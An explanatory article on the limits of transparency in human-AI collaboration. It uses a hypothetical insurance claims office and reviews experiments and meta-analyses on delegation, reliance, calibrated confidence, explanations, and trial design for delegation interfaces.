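# The limits of transparency in human-AI collaboration, and guidelines for designing delegation interfaces

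## What transparency means when people work with AI

In research on how people work with AI, transparency means telling people that an AI is involved, how well it performs, how sure it is, why it gave an output, or what it is doing. In transparency-first design, giving people more of this information is the default way to improve joint work. People do need to know something about a partner to share work with it sensibly. In experiments, however, added information sometimes improves the decisions that a person and an AI reach together, often leaves them unchanged, and sometimes makes them worse.

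The difference matters most to people who design or judge delegation interfaces, which are the screens and controls people use to hand work to an AI, limit and monitor what it does, and take the work back.

### A claims office and three ways to share its work

Suppose a claims handler and an AI in an insurance office can each read a claim and decide whether it is valid. This scenario is plausible. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* describes how the insurer Allianz Partners used AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves) to cut claims processing from days to minutes, while people still made the final decision.

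Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a month, 800 for broken windscreens and 200 for water damage. The AI is right on 95% of the windscreen claims and 70% of the water damage claims. The handler is right on 85% of both. Alone, the handler would get 850 claims right and the AI would get 900. If the AI took the windscreens and the handler took the water damage, they would get 930. Researchers call this synergy because the person and AI together do better than either would alone. To count as augmentation, they would only need to beat the handler's 850.

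In an advice setting, the AI marks each claim "pay" or "reject" and the handler makes the final decision. She sees every claim and has to judge whether the AI's recommendation on that claim is right.

Delegation means that one party hands a claim to the other, who completes it. The handler can send all windscreen claims to the AI and never look at them again, or the AI can settle the claims that look clear and pass the rest to her. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical papers, argues that when stakes are high, agents should defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. Whoever assigns the claim has to judge who is more likely to get it right, perhaps before either has studied it.

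An agent can also carry out the whole task. It reads the claim, writes to the garage for a missing invoice, checks the policy, orders the payment and informs the customer. The handler supervises and may have to answer permission prompts, which are requests to approve the agent's next action. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) treats delegation as something people keep adjusting during the work, as they decide which parts to hand to the AI, how much of its output to check and when to take over again. On that view, a handler who delegates a lot and steps in promptly when something goes wrong may be overseeing the agent better than one who delegates little and checks nothing.

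Whether information is useful can depend on how the person and the AI divide the work. An explanation of why the AI rejected a claim may help a claims handler who is deciding whether to accept the rejection, but it comes too late for a handler who has to choose beforehand which claims to give the AI.

### What an interface can tell people

"More transparency" can mean at least seven different things on the claims screen.

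| Information | What the handler might see | When she can see it |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI is involved | "An AI assessed this claim" | Before or with the claim |
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 90% of claims" | Before any claim |
| Accuracy by type of case | "95% on windscreens, 70% on water damage" | Before any claim |
| Confidence in this case | "Reject, 80% sure" | With the claim |
| Explanation | "The stain looks older than the reported leak" | With the claim |
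| Displayed reasoning | The step-by-step text a language model shows before or beside its answer | With the claim |
| Record of actions | "10:02 opened policy, 10:20 ordered payment" | During and after the task |

A handler who knows only that the AI is right on 90% of claims, and that she is right on 85%, has good reason to give it every claim, which yields 900 correct decisions. A breakdown of accuracy by claim type lets her choose which claims to delegate and reach 930. This breakdown is a kind of contextual information, which means information beyond the AI's output, such as its accuracy on a type of case or the distribution of outcomes in the data. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) likewise divides performance information into levels, according to how much it reveals about the AI's limitations.

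Confidence applies to a single claim, whereas accuracy is measured over many past claims. Confidence figures are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. For example, about eight in ten claims marked "80% sure" should turn out to be correct.

Explanations and displayed reasoning are easy to confuse. An explanation identifies what led to an output. Displayed reasoning is text the model generates on its way to an answer, and it may or may not reflect what determined that answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) treats brief and extensive displayed reasoning as separate options. It focuses on decisions where the person knows something the AI does not, as when a claims handler knows that the claimant's street flooded last week.

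A record of actions shows what an agent did, with or without its reasons. In practice, one display may combine this record with other information. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026), about coding agents and similar tools that work through a text window, points out that the same stream of text serves as conversation, explanation, chronological record and the place where users approve actions. This is convenient, but makes it hard to tell afterwards which kind of information helped.

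### Where transparency-first design came from

The idea of transparency comes partly from research on automated cockpits and control rooms. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that designers expected it to eliminate. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed missing feedback. He cited a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The crew had noticed nothing, and had no time to work out the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. Norman suggested that a human co-pilot would have remarked on having to correct more and more.

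When people lack feedback from automation, giving them more information seems likely to help. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See advised designers to show the automation's past performance, how that performance depends on the situation, and intermediate results in a form operators can follow. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory (2014) sorted the information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, level 2 its reasoning and the constraints it considers, and level 3 its predictions, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. They did not insist on showing all of it, since an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

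Explainable AI brought the same hope to machine learning, whose best-performing models were also the hardest to understand. DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a four-year explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that an explanation should improve the user's mental model of the system, which should improve the user's decisions and performance. The programme addressed delegation as well as advice, covering both an analyst who receives recommendations and an operator who decides which future tasks to delegate to autonomous systems.

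The third source is regulation. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) traces compulsory disclosure in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Governments turn to disclosure, such as calorie counts on menus, when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Laws that require companies to reveal the use of an AI are also a form of compulsory disclosure.

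*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build systems out of several language-model agents, still starts from the view that designing for transparency is crucial for accountability, well-calibrated trust and the performance of human-AI teams. Accountability is separate from performance, because a claimant may be entitled to know that an AI rejected her claim even if knowing this improves nobody's decisions. Experiments can, however, test the claim about performance.

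### The argument and its four premises

Lee and See describe a path from display to belief, from belief to trust, and from trust through intention to actual reliance. The Army report by Chen and colleagues has information producing calibrated trust, calibrated trust producing the right choice about when to use the automation, and the right choice producing better performance. Put together with DARPA's version, the case for transparency-first design rests on four premises:

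1. People attend to the information.
2. They understand it.
3. It corrects their beliefs about the AI and about themselves.
4. The corrected beliefs change the right decisions.

Research on safety warnings arrived at a very similar chain. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) summarises a model in which a warning has to catch and hold attention, then pass through comprehension, beliefs and motivation before it affects behaviour. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) adds that processing can stop at any stage. The whole chain can therefore fail often even when each link usually holds. If each of the four premises held for four handlers in five, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about two in five.

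Some transparency failures do more harm than others. Information that nobody reads mostly leaves decisions unchanged, but if people misread information or apply it to the wrong claims, the office can end up worse off than if it had shown them nothing.

**Attention.** After a few hundred claims, a handler may no longer notice the "80% sure" beside each recommendation. Norman describes a flight on which the autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by slowly turning the control wheel in full view of the crew. Neither pilot noticed until the flight engineer had reported an odd fuel reading. Making everything more prominent is a poor remedy, since Norman also complains of cockpits with too many alarms, and Chen and colleagues expect the operator's workload to rise with the amount of information. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), on how conversational AI should present its sources, also warns that transparency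 cues may draw people away from evaluating the evidence. For example, a handler might read the AI's neat sentence about the stain without opening the photographs.

**Understanding.** If an AI marks an insurance claim "Reject, 80% sure", it means that the claim is probably invalid. A hurried handler may take it to mean that the claim is probably fraudulent and refer an honest customer for investigation, when the policy just does not cover the damage. Accuracy figures can also be misunderstood. Suppose that 100 of the month's 1,000 claims are invalid, and that the AI is right on 90% of the valid claims and 90% of the invalid ones. It correctly rejects 90 invalid claims and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 valid ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes even though it is 90% accurate. More detail about the model's workings does not necessarily prevent these misunderstandings. Gunning and Aha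 concede that a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation.

**Beliefs.** Suppose the handler has read and understood that the AI is right on 70% of water damage claims. To use the figure, she must also know her own accuracy on them. If she is right on 85% but believes she is right on only 60%, she will pass all 200 to the AI, and the office will get 140 correct decisions instead of 170. She lacks metaknowledge, the knowledge of which cases she can and cannot solve herself, and she can't get it from facts about the AI. Lee and See included self-confidence in their model for a related reason. Operators who are sure of themselves and distrust the automation tend to keep manual control, whether or not their judgment is better.

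She can also form a wrong belief about the AI from accurate information. If she is told that it is weak on water damage, she may come to distrust it in general. Suppose she takes back the water damage claims, which gains 30 correct decisions, and also half of the windscreen claims, which loses 40. The total falls from 900 to 890, slightly worse than if she had handed the AI everything. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that attaches to particular functions of a system. Explanations may not give her this, because according to *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), they do not reliably help users tell when a system will succeed and when it will fail.

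**Decisions.** A handler can hold entirely correct beliefs and still overrule the AI on the wrong claims. In the advice setting, suppose she has no time to investigate. She knows that about 60 of the AI's 200 water damage recommendations are wrong, but not which ones, so she overrules 60 of them. On average, 42 of those were right and 18 were wrong. She therefore makes 116 correct decisions, compared with 140 if she had accepted every recommendation. Knowing how often the AI errs helps her only if she can spot the errors or has time to decide the claims herself.

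Researchers call it over-reliance when someone uses the AI where it is wrong and the person alone would have been right, and under-reliance when someone doesn't use it where it is right and the person is wrong. A handler who overrules the AI on claims at random can reduce over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance. Lee and See list other obstacles that can keep people from acting on a sound intention, such as lack of time and the effort of engaging the automation. With an agent, the obstacle may be timing. If the record shows at 10:25 that the agent ordered a payment at 10:20 without checking the policy's exclusions, the handler now has an accurate belief about the agent but can no longer decide whether to make that payment. To prevent such payments, the office would have to hold each one until she had read the record.

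## How to measure whether added information helps

An office that adds information to its delegation screen can judge the result by asking handlers whether they trust the AI, counting how many claims they hand over to it, or counting how many claims the handlers and the AI get right between them. Only the last directly measures the quality of joint decisions. It also takes the most work, because someone has to establish the right answer to every claim and, ideally, what the handler and the AI would each have decided alone.

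### Counting correct decisions

Let H be the number of cases the person gets right alone, A the number the AI gets right alone, and T the number they get right together, all on the same cases. Augmentation requires T to exceed H, and synergy requires T to exceed both H and A. The effect of added information is a separate measure, equal to T with the information minus T without it. It can be large even when the team does worse than the AI alone.

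In delegation, over-reliance means handing over a claim that only the handler would have got right, and under-reliance means keeping one that only the AI would have got right. On all other claims her choice does not affect the total. So:

*team correct = cases both get right + delegated cases that only the AI gets right + kept cases that only the person gets right*

The formula assumes that the handler is as accurate on the claims she keeps as she would be if she decided all of them. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, delegation leaves her more time for each remaining claim.

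In a hypothetical batch of 100 claims, the handler and the AI would both be right on the same 58, only the AI on 22, only the handler on 12, and neither on 8. Alone, the handler would get 70 right and the AI 80. If each claim went to whichever of them would get it right, the total would be 92.

At first the delegation screen has no information about the AI. The office then tries two panels. Suppose Panel A shows the AI's overall accuracy and Panel B shows its accuracy by type of claim, with these invented results:

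| | No panel | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right: delegated, of 22 | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| Only the handler right: kept, of 12 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Cases of under-reliance | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Cases of over-reliance | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Team correct, including the 58 | 76 | 80 | 85 |

Both panels improve on the bare screen. With Panel A, the team only equals the AI alone, so the office could get the same 80 correct decisions by sending every case to the AI and giving the handler other work. With Panel B, the team achieves synergy, meaning it outperforms both the AI alone and the handler alone.

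In this ranking, every error costs the same. Panel A leads to seven more cases of over-reliance than Panel B and two fewer of under-reliance. Panel A is the better choice if a mistake on a claim that only the AI gets right costs more than three and a half times as much as a mistake on a claim that only the handler gets right. This might be the case if the AI is good at spotting large forged invoices.

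### Why delegation rates and trust scores are poor substitutes

A system log usually records the share of all claims that the handler delegates. That share includes the 66 claims on which it makes no difference who decides. Of the 34 claims on which it does make a difference, she delegates 30 with Panel A and 21 with Panel B. If she also delegates 30 of the other 66 with Panel A and 39 with Panel B, the logged delegation rate is 60% for both panels.

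Counting delegations only among the 34 claims doesn't fix the problem. With a hypothetical Panel C, she might delegate 12 of the claims that only the AI gets right and 9 of the claims that only she gets right. That is 21 of 34, the same as with Panel B, but the team total is 58 + 12 + 3 = 73, which is worse than with no panel.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how much a person relies on the AI from how well she chooses when to rely on it. Her reliance level is the probability that she goes with the AI when they disagree. (When the only answers are "pay" and "reject", they disagree on the 34 claims that only one of them gets right.) The researchers then calculate the score an ideal decision-maker would get with the same reliance level. The gap between that score and the best possible score is reliance loss. The rest of the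 team's shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from relying on the AI in the wrong cases.

With Panel A, an ideal handler who had to delegate 30 of the 34 claims would include all 22 that only the AI gets right and 8 that only she gets right, and would score 84. The best possible score is 92, so Panel A's reliance loss is 8 claims and its discrimination loss is 4. Panel B's reliance loss is 1 and its discrimination loss is 6. A reminder to delegate less might help alongside Panel A, but it would do almost no good alongside Panel B, because the handler already delegates about the right number of claims and needs help recognising which ones to delegate.

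Confusing the two kinds of loss has led researchers to the wrong remedy. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The researchers suggested that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that people did over-rely on the AI, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

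A designer who measures only trust ratings can miss the effect of added information. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people and gave each of them 30 cases of one kind: hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images, or photographs of birds. For each task, one group worked without AI, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a line of text whenever a case belonged to a type on which the AI often failed, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". On two similar species of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse than people without AI, and the extra line removed this deficit. Yet people who saw the line and people who saw only the answers gave similar ratings for how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and how likely they were to use it again,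 although with about 25 people in each group, a small difference in ratings could have gone undetected.

### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They gathered every experiment they could find, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 106 experiments, they calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

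| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

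Two of their examples come from the experiment by Cabrera et al. In the fake hotel review task, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. In the bird task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%. The team figures are for people who saw the extra line about the AI's weak spots. Without that line, the team did not outperform both the people alone and the AI alone on any task.

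In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that it matters so much who is better alone because people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Arithmetic may also explain part of the effect. In the batch of 100 claims, a handler who starts from full delegation can gain at most 12 correct decisions by keeping claims, and can lose up to 22. The stronger the AI is relative to her, the larger the possible loss is relative to the possible gain, even if her judgment about when to trust it stays the same. The meta-analysis does not separate these explanations.

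Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to synergy or augmentation, which is their most awkward result for transparency-first design. They recommend that researchers focus less on these features and more on the type of task, the relative ability of the two partners and how they divide the work. I² was 97.7% for synergy, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between studies or conditions rather than sampling chance. An average effect near zero could therefore hide explanations that helped in some settings and hurt in others. The comparison is also between experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not.

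The result is also based on much more evidence about advice than about delegation. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments fixed in advance which subtasks would go to the person and which to the AI. Their four effect sizes showed an average synergy of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although the gain on creative tasks was not clearly different from zero.

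### What stronger AI changes

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, and all the studies appeared before July 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor that AI agents keep up to date, covers only generative AI. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53, and average synergy was −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, in an almost completely new set of studies.

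The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, though, compared with 451 for augmentation, because most researchers still do not report how the AI would have done alone. Without that result, readers cannot tell whether the person added anything. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed more augmentation, and those that divided the labour between the person and the AI showed more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they ran many comparisons and the experiments differed in other respects. The findings justify testing explanations again with current models, but they are too weak to overturn the earlier null result.

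A stronger AI makes synergy harder to achieve. Suppose a new model gets 95 of the 100 claims right while the handler still gets 70. Both might be right on 67, only the AI on 28, only the handler on 3, and neither on 2. She can add at most 3 correct decisions, and she loses that gain if she wrongly keeps 3 of the 28. Information that leads her to keep more claims is likely to do harm unless it is very precise. Information that leads her to leave more claims to the AI could raise the team's score considerably, but hardly above the AI's own score.

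It may still make sense to involve her, because she may know things about certain claims that no model has access to, or the law may require a person to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that in work such as radiology or bail decisions, a person may be worth including if she prevents a few very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Where full automation is ruled out, augmentation is a sensible target. An office should decide which of these reasons applies before it picks a measure, because a panel meant to help catch rare, serious errors could do so and still lower average accuracy.

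### What an ideal decision-maker could have done

A low team score doesn't necessarily mean that the person decided badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that in many experiments nobody could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in how people decided. Only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition to work out the best decision, and another 3 did so in some conditions.

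Hullman and colleagues' main example is an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants see the details of a flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and the AI's confidence. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they will lose 50 cents for every wrong choice. But the researchers running the study never tell them how often flights are late, or exactly what the confidence figure measures. Participants who also see an explanation follow the AI's wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfectly rational participant would not have known when to follow the AI.

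Scoring raises a similar problem. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers paid participants according to one rule but judged their decisions by another. A claims handler would be in the same position if her manager told her to avoid complaints and then assessed her on the money she saved.

The objection weakens claims that people are irrational, but it doesn't undermine comparisons between screens. If a researcher randomly assigns people to two screens and one group does better, the screen caused the difference, as Hullman and colleagues accept. The objection also applies to the meta-analyses, because some of the missing synergy may reflect participants who had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results included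 participants who learned the right answer after each case.

A value-of-information benchmark makes it possible to check in advance whether people could have done better. It starts from an imaginary decision-maker who understands everything on the screen, draws the right conclusions from it and always takes the action with the best expected result. Then:

*value of an item = her expected score with the item − her expected score without it*

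In the office with 800 windscreen claims and 200 water damage claims, knowing the AI's accuracy on each type raises an ideal handler's score from 900 to 930, so the breakdown can improve a handler's score by up to 30 claims a month. If the AI were 90% accurate on both types, the breakdown wouldn't improve the score at all, however well the office presented it.

The same sum is revealing for the fake hotel reviews. Each participant saw 20 ordinary reviews, on which the AI was right 19 times, 5 short reviews on which it was right twice, and 5 reviews full of exclamation marks on which it was right once. Accepting every answer would have given 22 correct out of 30, or 73%. There were only two possible answers, so when a line of text revealed that the AI was 20% accurate on a type of review, the best response was to choose the opposite. An ideal reader of those lines would have got 19 + 3 + 4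 = 26 right, or 87%. The participants who saw them got 69%. The information they needed was on the screen, and Cabrera et al. suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to overrule it. (The experiment also had a flaw that Hullman and colleagues often found elsewhere: participants were under the impression that the AI was 90% accurate overall. Since everyone who saw the AI's answers had received the same wrong figure, the comparison between screens survives.)

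Hullman and colleagues divide the gap between real and ideal performance into four losses. People may start with wrong assumptions about how common each outcome is, fail to extract the information in a display, update their beliefs badly, or choose a poor action given what they believe. These losses are similar to the four premises of transparency-first design, but have the advantage that researchers can try to measure each one, for instance by asking participants for a probability as well as a decision.

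In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation computed from the details of a case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Any benefit must come from helping real people use the information they already have. To find out how much usable information people are missing, a designer needs only a pilot without explanations. In a re-analysis of two experiments, Guo and colleagues found that people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive had missed a great deal of it, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. For people judging whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost no useful information that their own decisions didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

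In the deception experiment, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, while highlights that reflected the AI's actual prediction raised it by 10, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the explanation's apparent benefit may have had nothing to do with its content.

The benchmark can also help an office choose between AI models by measuring how much each model adds to what the person already uses. To test this, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AIs. One of the AIs drew on two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. This AI reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, a very small difference. The difference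 grew to 6.9 against 5.3 when the screen also highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked.

Guo and colleagues found a much larger waste in data from an earlier study of deepfake videos. The AI's predictions alone carried about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have got from all the available information, while the decisions people made after seeing those predictions carried about 30%.

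### Designing a trial

According to Vaccaro, who is quoted by MIT Sloan, organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and randomised tests of people, AI and the combination can correct this. To judge added information as well, the claims office needs more groups, or arms. For two items, such as accuracy by claim type and a confidence figure, they would be:

| Arm | What the office learns |
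|---|---|
| Handlers alone | The baseline for augmentation |
| AI alone, on the same claims | The second baseline for synergy |
| Handlers and AI, no added information | The baseline for both items |
| The same, plus accuracy by type | The effect of that item alone |
| The same, plus confidence | The effect of that item alone |
| The same, plus both items | Whether the items help or hinder each other |

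The AI-alone arm needs no participants and costs little, so there is little excuse for leaving it out, as many published experiments do. The combined arm matters because two items that each help on their own may compete for attention, or one may make the other redundant. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since four items require 16 versions of the screen, so it makes sense to drop any item that the benchmark shows to be nearly worthless. Given the results with random highlighting, an office that tests explanations should consider adding an arm with a dummy explanation of the same size.

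The office should assign handlers to arms at random, draw the claims from its real mix of work, and tell everyone how it weighs a wrongly paid claim against a wrongly rejected one. It needs a trustworthy answer for each claim, perhaps from senior assessors who do not know what the handler or the AI decided. To count over-reliance and under-reliance, it must also know what each handler would have decided on the claims she delegated. Guo and colleagues favour experiments in which people answer every case alone before they see the AI's recommendation. In a delegation trial, the handlers could decide the same claims in a separate session, but not immediately beforehand, because they would then be delegating claims they had already studied.

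The numbers required are larger than most people expect. To distinguish a team that is right 76% of the time from one that is right 81% of the time, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.81 × 0.19) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,055 independent decisions.*

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. Decisions by the same handler are correlated, because careful handlers tend to be right more often than careless ones. If each handler decides *m* claims and the correlation between her results is *r*, the office must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 30 claims each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45, which means about 2,585 decisions, or 87 handlers, in every arm. Cabrera et al. had about 25 people and 750 decisions per group. That was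 enough to detect large effects, but a non-significant result from a study of this size does not rule out an improvement of five points.

Few claims offices have 87 handlers to spare, let alone several times that many. A smaller office can have each handler use different versions of the screen in random order. This removes much of the variation between people, but what a handler learns from one version may carry over to the next. If records of past claims show how accurate the AI and the handlers are on each type, the office can also calculate how much a breakdown would help an ideal handler before building a panel. It may find that it doesn't need one, because a fixed rule that sends each type of claim to whoever is better at it would achieve the same result.

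## Deciding who assigns each case, the person or the AI

A fixed rule can assign claims, or the handler can open each claim and choose whether to keep it or give it to the AI. Alternatively, the AI can process every claim first, settle those it is confident enough about and pass the rest to the handler. Each arrangement depends on different knowledge.

| Who assigns | Basis for the choice | What it depends on |
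|---|---|---|
| The office, beforehand | The type of claim | Reliable records of how accurate the handler and the AI are on each type |
| The handler | Her impression of each claim | Her ability to tell which claims she would get right |
| The AI | Its confidence in each claim | Confidence scores that match how often the AI is right |

When the AI assigns, the simplest rule is a threshold *t*:

*if the AI's confidence is at least t, the AI decides; otherwise the person decides*

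A natural value for *t* is the person's average accuracy, because below that level she probably has the better chance of being right. Suppose the handler is right on 85% of all claims, as before, and the AI is still right on 95% of windscreen claims and 70% of water damage claims. Its confidence is well calibrated but varies within each type:

| Claims | Number | AI's confidence | Who decides if *t* is 85% | Correct |
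|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear windscreen | 700 | 99% | AI | 693 |
| Unclear windscreen | 100 | 67% | Handler | 85 |
| Clear water damage | 100 | 90% | AI | 90 |
| Unclear water damage | 100 | 50% | Handler | 85 |

The total is 953, compared with 930 when the office sends all windscreens to the AI and all water damage to the handler. The threshold rule could do worse in practice, because claims that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her. If she were right on only 70% of the 200 claims she receives, the total would be 923, which is still above the AI's 900 but below the fixed division's 930.

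### People delegating to an AI, and an AI delegating to people

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared people delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to people. In their first experiment, 449 online workers looked at 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals and chose one of ten labels for each. One group worked alone. People in a second group knew how accurate an image-recognition AI was overall, and could press a button to delegate an image to it without seeing its answer. They earned five cents for each correct label, whether they or the AI chose it.

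A third group also labelled every image. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had passed on only the images where its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, if either being right were enough | 89.9% |

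The team therefore beat the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating, and its accuracy was then close to the upper limit. This didn't require especially skilled people, since only 3 of the 146 pairings of a person with the AI did worse than the AI alone. The exact threshold also mattered little, because any value between 65% and 81% gave an accuracy above 84%. People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people who couldn't.

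People may delegate few cases to an AI because they lack a good strategy or dislike handing work to a machine. Fügener and colleagues tested both possibilities in a second experiment, in which 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group received no advice, a second was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for a third the system delegated those images automatically. The group without advice delegated 13% of images, while each of the other groups delegated about 34%. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% without advice to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation. Neither of the two higher figures differed significantly from the 77.0% the AI achieved alone.

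People who received the strategy followed it diligently, and all the groups delegated more of the images that they thought were hard. But they misjudged which images were hard. Average certainty rose with average accuracy on the 59 images that most unaided people could label, but was almost unrelated to accuracy on the 41 harder ones, so the choice of which hard images to delegate was close to random.

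People's certainty ratings partly tracked their accuracy. In the group without advice, people were right on 43% of the images they kept with the lowest certainty and 87% of those they kept with the highest. The analysis of hard images compares averages across people, so it could miss someone who knows exactly which dog breeds she can recognise. The evidence that people weren't reluctant to delegate is also imperfect, because with automatic delegation some may have overstated their certainty to keep an image. Still, missing metaknowledge is a better main explanation for the poor results than a bad strategy or a dislike of AI.

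### Why facts about the AI cannot replace metaknowledge

Even a handler who knows how accurate she and the AI are on a type of claim can still delegate the wrong ones.

Suppose she knows that the AI is right on 70% of water damage claims and does no worse on the ones she finds hard. If she handled all 200 of the month's claims herself, she would get all 140 easy ones and half of the 60 hard ones right, for her usual total of 170. If she could recognise the hard claims and delegated only those, the total would rise to 182. If she delegated 60 claims at random, it would fall to 161. She knows the AI's accuracy equally well in both cases, so the difference comes from whether she can recognise which claims are hard for her.

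The AI's confidence in each claim is a partial exception. If she saw it before delegating, she could apply the threshold rule herself, knowing only her own average accuracy. But software can apply that rule without her. She can do better than the rule only if she can also tell which claims she is unusually likely to get right, which again takes metaknowledge.

Some explanations may help people develop it, but showing them their mistakes may not be enough. In a third experiment by Fügener and colleagues, with 289 people, one group saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer after every image. Their accuracy was 54.4%, against 53.4% without this feedback, and they delegated no more often.

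### How people respond when an AI assigns their work

The 87% in the first experiment is calculated from the answers of people who labelled all 100 images and did not know that an AI might be selecting among the images. If they had known, they might have tried harder, or resented it.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 196 participants, who each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The researchers had trained one model to label the images and another, using earlier participants' answers, to predict whether a person would label an image correctly. The system passed an image to a person when the second model's confidence that the person would be correct was higher than the first model's confidence in its own label. This improves on a single threshold because it accounts for which images people find hard.

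| | Knew the AI had chosen their images | Did not know | Saw randomly chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy, out of 7 | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in performance and all of the improvement in satisfaction to self-efficacy, a person's belief in her own ability to do the task. The direction of cause is less certain, because participants rated their self-efficacy after the task. Those who received AI-selected images had worked on images that suited people, so they may have felt capable because they had done well.

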